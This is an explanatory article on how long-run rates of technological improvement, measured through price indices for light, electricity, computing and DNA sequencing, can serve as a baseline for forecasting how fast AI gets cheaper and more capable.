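# Long-run rates of technological improvement as a baseline for forecasting AI capability growth

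## What is a rate of technological improvement, and how does it serve as a baseline?

A rate of technological improvement is the speed at which a technology becomes cheaper or better. Economists and historians have measured such rates for lighting, electricity, computing, batteries, DNA sequencing and dozens of other technologies, in some cases over more than a century. The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage a year, so a single number can summarize decades of improvement, though that number differs a great deal between technologies. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use these rates as a baseline, which is how fast they would expect a new technology to improve, based on past technologies, before looking at its details.

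People disagree over whether AI is improving unusually fast partly because they measure different things or state the same thing in different units.

### Some vocabulary from AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. Its developer tunes these numbers on data, a process called training. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Westenberg explains in the newsletter essay *Is Compute the New Oil?* that both consist largely of multiplications. The industry calls the capacity to do these multiplications "compute".

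Language models read and write text in tokens, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* defines as small chunks of a few letters or a short word each. Developers charge by the million tokens. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score models. One example is GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology.

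The cost of an answer is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. Reasoning models use many tokens because they work through a problem at length before answering. If the price per token halves but the model uses four times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much.

### Price, performance and productivity

Technological improvement can be measured by price, performance or productivity. A price measure tracks what customers pay for the same service over time. The main difficulty is holding the service constant as products change. A performance measure tracks what the best available product can do, whatever it costs. Productivity is output per unit of input, such as a dollar, an hour of work, a quantity of computation or, for a whole economy, a combined unit of labour and capital.

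A chip's price can rise while the price per unit of performance falls, so someone who tracked only the price of Nvidia's top chip could wrongly conclude that computing had become more expensive. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, compares two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the much newer GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

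AI models show the same split, with the best model getting more expensive to build while last year's abilities get cheaper to buy. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, argue that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on models that cost more to run, so scores alone may misrepresent capability per dollar. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk posted online by the research group FAR.AI, describes how reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Training costs are climbing by 3.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's trend figures, updated in November 2026.

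The measured rate also depends on which service is being priced. Zhu (2026) finds in *The Price of Intelligence* that the quality-adjusted price of AI per token has fallen, but the same data do not establish that the price per completed task has.

Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with technology. Westenberg reports that Amazon's cloud business raised its hourly charge for an H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, by 15% between August and October, from $5.19 to $5.97. The chip had not changed, but chips were in short supply. Any price series reflects shortages, profit margins and subsidies as well as technological improvement. These other factors can outweigh the improvement over a few months, but they matter much less over several decades because a margin can only shrink so far, so there is good reason to trust long series more than short ones.

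### Four ways to state one rate

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by 47% a quarter, according to an estimate that Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

After one quarter, 53% of the price remains. The falls compound, so after four quarters the remainder is 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.079. The price therefore falls by about 92% over the year. The annual factor, which is how many times cheaper something becomes in a year, is the reciprocal of what remains. Here it is 1/0.079, or 12.7, which Roodman and Bye round to 13x. A price that falls 13x a year is 1/13 of its original level after one year and 1/169 after two. In their illustration, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later.

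The log rate is the natural logarithm of the annual factor, so a factor of 13 gives a log rate of about 2.56. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by the log rate gives the halving time, which here is 0.27 of a year, or about 3.3 months if one starts from the unrounded 47%. For something that rises, such as the speed of a chip, the same division gives the doubling time.

In general, if a price goes from P₀ to P₁ over t years:

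- annual factor F = (P₀/P₁)^(1/t)
- percentage fall in a year = 100 × (1 − 1/F)
- log rate g = ln F
- halving time in years = 0.693/g

The table applies these formulas to AI and two older technologies. The annual factors for the older technologies come from Epoch AI, as reported by the Portuguese technology site Pplware in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

| | Annual factor | Fall in a year | Log rate | Halving time |
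|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity, 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 5% | 0.05 | 14 years |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 46% | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Fixed level of AI performance, since 2023 | 13x | 92% | 2.56 | 3.3 months |

Percentages are the most familiar of the four and the worst for fast-falling prices, because the closer a percentage fall gets to 100, the more a small difference in it changes the rate of improvement. A fall of 50% a quarter is 16x a year, 52% is 19x, and 66% is 75x.

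Percentage changes depend on which value is the base, and successive ones don't add up. Log changes avoid both problems. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1980) uses the example of two goods priced at 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second costs 25% more than the first, but the first costs only 20% less than the second. The log change is 0.223 in one direction and −0.223 in the other. Log changes can also be added over time, whereas two successive rises of 5% make a total rise of 10.25% rather than 10%.

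They then show that the natural logarithm is the only suitable measure. If a measure H is additive, a change by a factor p followed by a change by a factor q gives H(pq) = H(p) + H(q). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Of these, only the natural logarithm also agrees with ordinary percentages when changes are small.

The Nvidia chips provide a check. Their performance rose 200-fold, which has a natural log of 5.3, and their price rose 5.5-fold, which has a natural log of 1.7. The difference, 3.6, is the natural log of the 37-fold gain in performance per dollar.

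Expressing improvement as an annual factor requires a quantity with a true zero, such as dollars or calculations per second. Many measures of AI capability lack one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. You can't convert that increase into an annual factor, because a model that scores 154 is not 10% more capable than one that scores 140, just as a day at 22°C is not 10% hotter than a day at 20°C.

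### What "four times faster" means

Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI performance is falling four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing did. As Pplware notes, this compares log rates (2.56 / 0.61 = 4.2). Dividing the annual factors instead gives 13/1.84, or about seven, and comparing the yearly percentage falls, 92% against 46%, gives two. All three calculations are correct and describe the same prices.

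The ratio of logs is the most useful to interpret. It means that DNA sequencing took about 4.2 years to fall in price by as much as AI did in one year, and it is the same over any length of time. The ratio of factors depends on the period measured, even if each technology's rate of improvement is constant. It is about 1.6 over a quarter, 7 over one year, and 50 over two years.

Ratios of annual factors exaggerate AI's lead over DNA sequencing but badly understate its lead over household electricity, which improved slowly. AI's log rate is more than fifty times that of electricity (Roodman and Bye give 54), but the ratio of their annual factors is only about 12. This ratio could never exceed 13, AI's own annual factor, because a technology that does not improve at all has an annual factor of 1.

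It is easy to confuse percentage declines with log rates. Roodman and Bye also report that the price of a given performance level falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, and they call the later pace half as fast. That is about right for the percentages, but in log rates, which they use to compare this decline with DNA sequencing, the later pace is a little over a third of the earlier one.

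### The baseline as a reference class

Forecasters distinguish an inside view from an outside view. With the inside view, they reason from the particulars of a case, which for AI would mean the chips on order, the research ideas being pursued and the data still available. With the outside view, they set those particulars aside and look at how similar cases turned out. The similar cases are the reference class, and their typical outcome is the base rate. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training AI forecasting agents, gives agents the usual advice to establish the base rate before considering the specifics and to anchor their first estimate to it, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate the forecast.

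The reference class for AI progress is earlier technologies, and the baseline depends on which ones are included. A baseline from household electricity would be 5% improvement a year, while one from DNA sequencing would be 46%. A narrow class of digital technologies is appealing because AI runs on computer chips and shares some of the causes of their progress. But such a class has too few members to give a good estimate of how far a new technology's rate of improvement might be from the average.

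AI also may not belong in any such class. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) single out how much AI systems speed up AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. (Language models wrote the report's first draft, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Lamps and batteries did no research on their successors. This difference seems a fair reason to treat the baseline as tentative, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because computers have long helped engineers design better computers, and the record of computing prices already includes whatever that contributed.

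People put a baseline to three different uses, and evidence that is good enough for one may be no help with another.

The simplest use of a baseline is to judge whether AI progress is unusual. This compares two past records, so both must use the same kind of measure. A price should be compared with a price, and each should be for a service that stays constant over time. The comparison doesn't predict future progress, because AI prices could have fallen faster than any earlier price and still level off next year.

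A baseline can also supply a prior for AI's future rate, which the forecaster then adjusts using evidence about AI itself. The size of the adjustment depends on how reliable AI's short record is as a guide to its long-run pace. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives equal weight to AI's recent 13x a year and to the 1.84x of DNA sequencing. Averaging the log rates gives 1.59, or 4.9x a year. Averaging the annual factors instead would give 7.4x, which is another reason to work in logs. Over five years, prices would fall about 2,800-fold at 4.9x a year and about 370,000-fold at 13x. The forecast therefore depends enormously on the weight, and the price data provide no formula for choosing it.

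Finally, a long-run rate can be one input to a larger forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe a family of "compute-centric" models, which project the arrival of highly capable AI from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. These models use the historical record only to predict the supply of computing, a technology with a long history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might develop past human level, uses this approach and treats compute growth as the more tractable part of the problem because it has been fairly steady for a decade or longer. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4x a year.

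The other inputs are less certain. The same study cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 6x a year, meaning that reaching a fixed level of performance takes about a sixth of the computation it took a year earlier. If both rates hold and the gains multiply, the computation available to developers effectively grows 24x a year. If the true figure for algorithms is 3x, it grows 12x a year, and after five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 32, even if the hardware trend has held.

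## How is the price of a product measured when the product keeps improving?

When a better product replaces an old one at a similar price, buyers get more for their money, but the price doesn't show it. For example, Berndt and Griliches (1993), in *Price Indexes for Microcomputers*, found that the average new personal computer model cost $3,618 in 1982 and $3,508 in 1988, a drop of 3%. Over the same six years, average memory rose from 95 to 1,069 kilobytes and processor speed more than tripled.

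To compare different methods of measuring price, suppose a company releases a new $100 hard drive every January. The first holds 1 terabyte (TB), the second 2 TB and the third 4 TB. Each year the company also releases a drive with half the capacity at half the price, and it keeps each old drive on its price list for one more year at the same price.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
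| New full-size drive | 1 TB, $100 | 2 TB, $100 | 4 TB, $100 |
| New half-size drive | 0.5 TB, $50 | 1 TB, $50 | 2 TB, $50 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hedonic index (new drives only) | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Dollars per terabyte (new drives) | 100 | 50 | 25 |

### Following unchanged products

A matched-model index compares the price of each product model with its price one period earlier, then averages the changes. Because the model is the same in both periods, differences in quality can't affect the comparison.

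In the example, the first year's drives still cost $100 and $50 in the second year, so the index does not change. The same happens a year later. All the improvement comes from new drives, and a new drive enters the comparison only in its second year, when its price has not changed.

The method works well if sellers cut the prices of old products to keep them competitive. Had the company reduced the 1 TB drive to $50 when the 2 TB drive came out, and done the same with its other old drives, the matched-model index would have fallen by the correct 50%. Microcomputer prices seem to have behaved somewhat like this at first. Berndt and Griliches compiled a comparison for 1982–87 in which matched-model indices fell by 20–26% a year relative to consumer prices, not far from the 24–30% in hedonic studies.

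### Estimating what quality is worth

A hedonic index compares the prices of products of different quality on sale at the same time to measure how much more a better one costs. Andrew Court introduced the method for cars in 1939, and Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, revived it by regressing car prices on horsepower, weight, length and features such as automatic transmission. Triplett, in *Hedonic Methods in Statistical Agency Environments*, credits Griliches's paper with starting the modern literature.

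With a single measure of quality, a common form of the regression is:

ln P(i,t) = α + β ln Q(i,t) + δ(t) + ε(i,t)

Here P(i,t) is the price of product i in period t, Q(i,t) is its quality, α is a constant and ε(i,t) is the variation that quality and time do not explain. The coefficient β is the percentage by which price rises when quality is 1% higher. The period effect δ(t) is the change in log price since the first period for a product of constant quality, so the index is 100 × exp(δ(t)). If several characteristics matter, each has its own coefficient.

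In any one year of the example, a new drive with twice the capacity costs twice as much, so β is 1. A new 1 TB drive costs $100 in the first year and $50 in the second, so δ is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the index is 50. In the third year δ is −1.39 and the index is 25.

This calculation requires the half-size drives. If the company sold only one new drive a year, capacity would always double exactly when the year changed, and the regression could not separate β from δ.

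Including the old drives in the regression also distorts its results. In the second year, a 1 TB drive costs $50 new but $100 left over from the year before, which weakens the link between capacity and price. A regression on all the drives listed in the second and third years gives a β of 0.5 and a price fall of 29% instead of 50%.

Even with good data, the measured price change can depend on which year's prices one uses to value quality. Griliches found that improvements in American cars accounted for the entire rise in their prices between 1950 and 1960 if he valued the improvements at what buyers paid for them in 1950. At 1960 values, they accounted for a little over half. Horsepower in particular had become much cheaper, so the same increase was worth less at 1960 prices. He concluded that the official consumer price index might have overstated the rise in car prices since 1937 by at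 least a third.

### Pricing the service directly

The simplest approach is to divide the product's price by the amount of what it provides, as in dollars per terabyte. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, priced computing performance this way and found that prices fell much faster than in the official statistics, which typically relied on measures of inputs. He also did this for light, whose price history goes back much further. Coyle and Nguyen used the approach for Amazon's cloud services because, according to Zhu, they had too few observations for a hedonic regression.

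Direct pricing requires a unit that captures nearly everything buyers want. It also assumes that twice as much of the service is worth exactly twice the price. That assumption holds for the invented drives, which is why the last two rows of the table agree, but it is often false for real products.

### How much the choice matters

The table below compares annual price falls from three studies: Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1993), in *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*; Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*; and, for the processors in desktop computers, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*

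| | Matched-model | Hedonic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, 1989–92 | 19% | 30% |
| Personal computers, 1995–99 | near zero | 15–19% |
| Microprocessors, 2000–04 | 48% | 42% |
| Microprocessors, 2004–09 | 26% | 46% |
| Microprocessors, 2009–13 | 6% | 42% |

The matched-model index went wrong for a different reason in each study. Berndt and colleagues could match very few computers from one year to the next. Only 14 of the 453 models in their 1991 data were still on sale unchanged in 1992, when prices fell fastest. They suspect that matches are scarcest when products are improving most.

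Pakes points out that a matched-model index averages only the products that stay on the market. About 85% of personal computers left the market within a year, and these tended to be the ones that new models had made obsolete. Their market value had fallen the most, so the index misses their declines.

Intel's price list made microprocessor prices hard to measure. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of the chip's introduction. It did the same for about 60% of chips introduced in 2004–09 and about 20% of those introduced after that. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had stopped cutting prices or was giving large customers unlisted discounts. Either way, the official producer price index, which tracks the prices of unchanged chips, almost stopped falling while new chips kept getting better.

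Their preferred hedonic index uses only the prices from each chip's first four quarters, to avoid stale prices. It measures quality by scores on standard computing tasks from SPEC, a non-profit that sets performance tests. They ran a separate regression for each pair of adjacent years and chained the results. The coefficient for 2008 relative to 2007, for example, is −0.721, which corresponds to a fall of about 51% in the quality-adjusted price.

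For 2009–13, the hedonic index would give a forecaster a baseline log rate of 0.54, nine times the official index's 0.06 for the same chips. The hedonic figure is much more believable here, because even the list prices of newly introduced chips were falling by about 11% a year before any adjustment for quality.

A hedonic regression can still misestimate price changes if it measures quality poorly. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the SPEC scores with technical characteristics such as clock speed and number of cores, the estimated annual price decline for 2009–13 shrank from 42% to 14%. Clock speeds had stalled after 2004 because faster chips ran too hot, and Intel was improving performance in other ways that the characteristics did not capture well.

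SPEC performance rose by 29% a year between 2004 and 2013 while the list prices of new chips fell by 11% a year, so the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. The hedonic index fell faster because a chip with 1% more performance typically cost 2–3% more, so the regression gave each gain in performance more than proportional weight. The 31% rate is the better measure for the price of a fixed amount of computation, while the hedonic rate is better for the price of a chip of given performance.

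Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet, raises the same problem for a service. In *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, Byrne, Corrado and Sichel built price indices for Amazon's processing, database and storage services, which all fell at double-digit annual rates from the start of 2014. An earlier version, cited in the Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020), found that between 2009 and the end of 2016 processing prices fell by about half, or roughly 9% a year, and storage prices by 70–80%, or roughly 15–20% a year. Processing prices fell much more slowly than chip prices, which isn't surprising, because a cloud customer also pays for buildings, electricity, staff and Amazon's profit.

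### What a hedonic index does not measure

β depends on both buyers and sellers, so in general it measures neither the value buyers place on quality nor the cost of producing it. Sherwin Rosen explained why in 1974. In his model, buyers with different tastes and sellers with different costs together produce a schedule of prices, one for each combination of characteristics, and the regression estimates that schedule.

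Pakes adds that sellers with market power charge a markup over cost, and that this markup changes when competitors release new products. A hedonic index can therefore fall without any technical progress. In *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2002) found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially, which may explain some of the steep fall in chip prices in the 1990s. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn against treating changes in chip prices as changes in the pace of technology, even over moderately long periods.

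The index also does not measure how much better off buyers are, though Pakes shows that it gives a lower bound. Suppose someone bought a computer for $2,000 last year, and this year's regression estimates the price of a computer with the same characteristics at $1,700. If her income fell by $300, she could still buy the same computer and have as much left for everything else. She might prefer one of the new models at this year's prices, and would then be better off than before. The improvement is therefore worth at least $300 to her, and the hedonic index understates the fall in her cost of living. This argument holds only if the old computer, or something close to it, is still available.

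### Can the adjustment go too far?

Feenstra and Knittel (2009), in *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, argue that a hedonic index can overstate quality improvement when a product is durable. People who expect more demanding software may buy more memory and speed than they can use at first. The index counts the extra capacity immediately, although the buyer gets little from it until the software arrives.

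To test this, they combined price data for desktop computers from 1997 to 2001 with purchase records from the University of California, Davis, and estimated how much computing service buyers got from each machine. Before 2000, an index built with the methods of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles official price indices, generally overstated how much the price of that service fell. By the end of 2001, the index and the price of that service matched quite closely.

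Defenders of hedonic methods had already answered earlier versions of the charge. Feenstra and Knittel cite Triplett's 1999 review, which found most of the proposed reasons for overstatement unpersuasive, and Landefeld and Grimm's 2000 study, which showed that official adjustments closely matched those in academic work. That match is only modestly reassuring, since both could share the same flaw. A better reply is that buyers eventually use much of the extra capacity, so counting it at purchase mostly records the gain too early. This timing error matters for a series covering two or three years but very little for one covering several decades.

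### The Boskin Commission

The measurement of quality became a political issue in the United States in the 1990s because the consumer price index determines annual increases in Social Security benefits and income-tax brackets. In 1996 a commission appointed by the Senate Finance Committee and chaired by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. The commission attributed 0.6 points of this to new products and unmeasured improvements in quality. An error of 1.1 points a year compounds to about 31% over 25 years.

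Many economists agreed that the index was biased upwards but disputed the size of the bias. Critics objected that the estimates for quality relied heavily on the commissioners' judgement, and economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics argued that the commission had given too little credit to the adjustments they already made. Congress did not cut the annual increases to offset the estimated bias, but the Bureau extended its use of hedonic methods, which Pakes describes as a controversial move. In the consumer price index, it began adjusting the prices of personal computers this way in 1998 and televisions in 1999, and in 2000 it added other products, including refrigerators, washing machines and college textbooks.

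## How fast did light, electricity and computing improve over the long run?

Few technologies have a price record that spans a century. Light has the longest record, because people have always needed it and a light meter can measure the output of a wood fire as well as that of a bulb. The records for computing and household electricity start in the nineteenth century.

### Light

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, priced light itself instead of candles, lamp oil or bulbs. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* explains why with a travel example. If people switch from sailing to flying and pay twice as much, it makes little sense for inflation statistics to record that the cost of the journey has doubled, because flying is faster and more convenient. The same applies when people switch from candles to electric light.

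Nordhaus measured light in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of visible light. A candle gives off about 13 lumens and a traditional 60-watt bulb about 860, so the bulb provides as much light in one hour as the candle does in 66. To work out what light cost, he needed to know how much light each device produced from a given amount of fuel, what the fuel cost, and what people earned. For old devices, he measured the light output himself. He told a radio programme carried by WFDD that he burned wood, and that he set up a primitive oil lamp in his dining room and read its output with a light meter. For the Babylonian period, he tracked down surviving economic data. Dividing the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours by the hourly wage gives the hours of work needed to buy them. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) reproduces the resulting series, from prehistory to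 1992.

HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists William Nordhaus's measurements of lighting efficiency. An open fire gave 0.00235 lumens per watt, a sesame-oil lamp 0.06, a sperm-whale wax candle 0.10, and an early town gas lamp 0.25. The gas lamp was only about four times as efficient as the sesame-oil lamp, a kind the Babylonians used. An electric filament lamp of 1883 gave 2.6 lumens per watt, and a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 gave about 68.

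The table shows how long 60 hours of work could provide as much light as a modern bulb. The figures come from press articles about the study in the Tampa Bay Times and the Cato Institute's clippings, and the annual factors are calculated from those figures.

| | Light from 60 hours of work | Annual factor since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Prehistoric wood fire | about 1 hour | |
| Babylonian oil lamp, about 1750 BC | 88 minutes | |
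| Tallow candle, late 18th century | 10 hours | 1.0005x |
| Electric bulb, 1950 | 28,723 hours | 1.05x |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1994 | over 51 years | 1.06x |

Lighting improved about a hundred times faster in the industrial era than before it. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) puts average progress in lighting at 0.2% a year over 6,000 years. That average is several times higher than the actual rate for nearly all of those years and far lower than the rate for the last two centuries.

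A separate record for Britain has a similar shape. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012) reports that the real price of light there fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, or 1.04x a year. Our World in Data, using research by Fouquet and Pearson, reports a 12,000-fold fall between the fourteenth century and 2006. If the two figures are consistent, the price fell only about fourfold in the four or five centuries before 1800.

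Progress was uneven even in the fast period. Our World in Data notes that the incandescent bulb barely improved for much of the twentieth century. Light became cheaper mainly because electricity did. Compact fluorescent lamps, which were five times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, then contributed a factor of five to the roughly 16-fold gain between 1950 and 1994. Without them, the annual factor for those years would be 1.03x instead of 1.06x, so a study that stopped a few years earlier would have found about half the rate.

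The labour price of light also reflects more than better lamps. Lighting efficiency rose about 900-fold between 1800 and 1992, or 3.6% a year, according to AIER, an American economic research institute. The amount of light an hour's work could buy rose about 45,000-fold over nearly the same period. The remaining factor of 50 came from energy becoming cheaper relative to wages, partly because wages rose as the economy became more productive. An inflation-adjusted price is therefore a better baseline for forecasting a technology than a price measured in hours of work.

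Conventional price indices missed almost all of the fall in the price of light. Nordhaus estimated that they had overstated the growth in that price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. An error of less than 4% a year, compounded over that period, produces a gap that size. The error arises much as it does in a matched-model index, because the indices leave out the gain from switching from candles to electric light.

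### Electricity

Epoch AI's price series for American household electricity runs from 1892 to 1973. The price fell about 5% a year, which compounds to a roughly fifty-fold drop over the 81 years.

Nordhaus gives a slightly higher figure of 6% a year for the half-century after electricity was introduced, but he measured the price relative to wages, which rose faster than other prices. His comparable figure for computing power is 47% a year over the six decades after the Second World War.

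The electricity series would show a somewhat slower average fall in price if it continued to the present, because American electricity became more expensive in real terms for about a decade after the first oil crisis in 1973.

### Computing from 1850 to 2006

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compiles price and performance data on 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to personal computers. It measures performance relative to a person working by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power.

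No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several together. He used the speed of addition for devices up to about 1944, formulas based on technical characteristics for the middle of the century, and standard test programs for later machines. One of the formulas, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is:

computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

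The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven in eight operations are additions. The numerator measures how much information each operation handles, so a machine scores higher if it works with longer numbers or has more memory.

Errors could build up over such a long chain. To check, Nordhaus had his colleague Ray Fair time an ordinary Dell computer on a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. The Dell then came out 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as powerful by the chained index. The two results are close, but the test covers only arithmetic, and people buy computers for much else.

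To calculate the cost of computation, he spread the price of each machine over its working life and added running costs. He assumed 10% real interest, 10% annual depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year.

The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable on both performance and price. Estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. For the abacus, he relied partly on a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which a Japanese champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator took 120 seconds. By this measure, the abacus was about four and a half times as fast as working by hand. Japanese licensing exams suggested that a user at the lowest grade was only about 10% faster than someone working by hand.

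From manual calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006, raw computing power rose about 2 trillion-fold. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell 7 trillion-fold, and its price in hours of work fell 73 trillion-fold. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 1.7 to 76 trillion.) The price in hours of work fell about ten times further because wages rose about tenfold relative to prices.

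Very little of the long-run improvement in computing happened before the Second World War. Burroughs claimed in a 1909 advertisement that a clerk with an adding machine worked six times as fast as one without, and Nordhaus puts the total gain from skilled clerks to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps tenfold. He describes the average gain before the war as around 3% a year, probably about the same as in the economy as a whole. His regression gives only 0.6% a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

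The trend then broke, most likely in 1944 according to a statistical test, though the test can't rule out the years on either side. During the 1940s, engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays and then to vacuum tubes, and learned to store programs in a computer's memory. The table shows the fall in the inflation-adjusted price of computing power in each period, from Nordhaus's regression.

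| | Log rate | Annual factor | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.01 | 1.01x | 1.1x |
| 1945–55 | 0.45 | 1.57x | 91x |
| 1955–65 | 0.43 | 1.53x | 70x |
| 1965–75 | 0.36 | 1.44x | 38x |
| 1975–85 | 0.22 | 1.24x | 9x |
| 1985–95 | 0.74 | 2.10x | 1,700x |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 1.84x | 440x |

Nordhaus puts the average improvement in computing since 1945 at 45% a year. This is a log rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 57% a year, or an annual factor of 1.57x. A 2002 draft by Nordhaus put the average since 1940 at close to 50%. The draft's other growth rates fit its totals only if they are ordinary percentages. If this one is too, the published estimate is the faster of the two.

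The cost of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year for two decades before Moore's law, which people often credit for rapid progress in computing. Those decades began with vacuum tubes and then moved to separate transistors. Moore's law dates from 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year.

Nordhaus could not explain why progress in computing slowed in the 1960s and 1970s. The speedup after 1985 is just as hard to anticipate from the history of light. The largest gains in lighting came from new kinds of lamp, but computers got cheaper fastest when their basic design was decades old and they already ran on microprocessors, which date from 1971.

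The rates for individual decades are less certain than the table suggests, because they depend on which tests are used. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew at a log rate of 0.62 in Nordhaus's index and 0.52 on WorldBench, a set of tests that the magazine *PC World* ran on everyday software. Results can differ much more over shorter periods. Between December 1998 and November 1999, the same 30 computers improved at 24% a year on one test suite and 38% on another, and Nordhaus never found out why. These differences are small next to the break in the 1940s, but they matter when comparing neighbouring decades.

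He also argues that the index probably understates progress, because each test includes only what the computers of its time could do. For example, no amount of money could have bought a simulation of a car crash in 1900.

### Computing since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022. They matched SPEC test scores to the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. They also used Epoch AI's data on graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel processors that developers use to train and run AI models.

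They estimate that the cost of computation on CPUs fell by a factor of 1.57 a year in 2000–05, 1.23 in 2005–15 and 1.03 in 2015–22. They report these declines as 19.5%, 9.0% and 1.4%, which are changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost. The table converts their estimates to annual factors.

| | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 1.57x | 1.23x | 1.03x |
| GPUs | | 1.39x (from 2006) | 1.21x |

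The CPU figures average four tests with widely different results. In 2015–22, the cost of running many whole-number tasks at once fell by a factor of 1.12 a year, but the cost of completing a single task with decimal numbers rose by 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and chip shortages after 2020 caused part of that rise, so the 1.03x figure probably understates technical progress.

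The estimated slowdown in computing as a whole depends on the weight given to GPUs, but Coyle and Hampton had no data on GPU use. Assuming GPUs made up 1% of computing in 2006, the combined annual factor for 2015–22 is 1.04x if their share grew by 10% a year and 1.21x if it grew by 30% a year.

Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates it to 2010, and Hampton (2023) describes it in a summary as slight. Their estimates don't really support any of these claims. The log rate for CPUs more than halved after 2005, and including GPUs hardly changes that. With the faster-growing GPU share, there was almost no further slowdown after 2015. They also chose 2005 and 2015 as the years when the trend could change, so the regressions can't show exactly when it did.

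Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted trends to Epoch AI's data on data-centre GPUs, the chips that now run AI. At a fixed precision of 16 bits per number, the price per teraflops (a trillion calculations a second) fell by about 30% a year, so performance for a given price improved by 1.43x a year. This is a little slower than the average for computing since 1945.

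Chips can also do more calculations per second when each number uses fewer bits, and successive generations have supported lower and lower precision. When Zheng and colleagues measured each chip at the lowest precision it supports, the price of computation fell about 41% a year, a 1.69x improvement. Lower precision therefore contributed a factor of about 1.18 a year, or 5.5 over a decade.

Whether to count the gain from lower precision depends on the purpose of the baseline. A coarse calculation is not the same product as a precise one, but the saving is real for someone whose AI model works equally well with either. The gain can't continue for long, because once numbers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, only two halvings remain before they reach a single bit. The 16-bit rate is therefore the safer choice for a projection over decades, and Zheng and colleagues used it in their own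 forecasts.

Even that rate depends on which chips are compared. The paper's two examples are Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017 and cost $92 per teraflops, and the B200 of 2024, which cost $16. Between those two chips, the price per teraflops fell by only 22% a year, compared with 30% for the full set.

### Forecasting from one period to the next

Computing became about 1,700 times cheaper between 1985 and 1995. A forecaster in 1985 who projected the previous decade's rate would have expected it to become nine times cheaper, and one who projected the average rate since 1945 would have expected 38 times.

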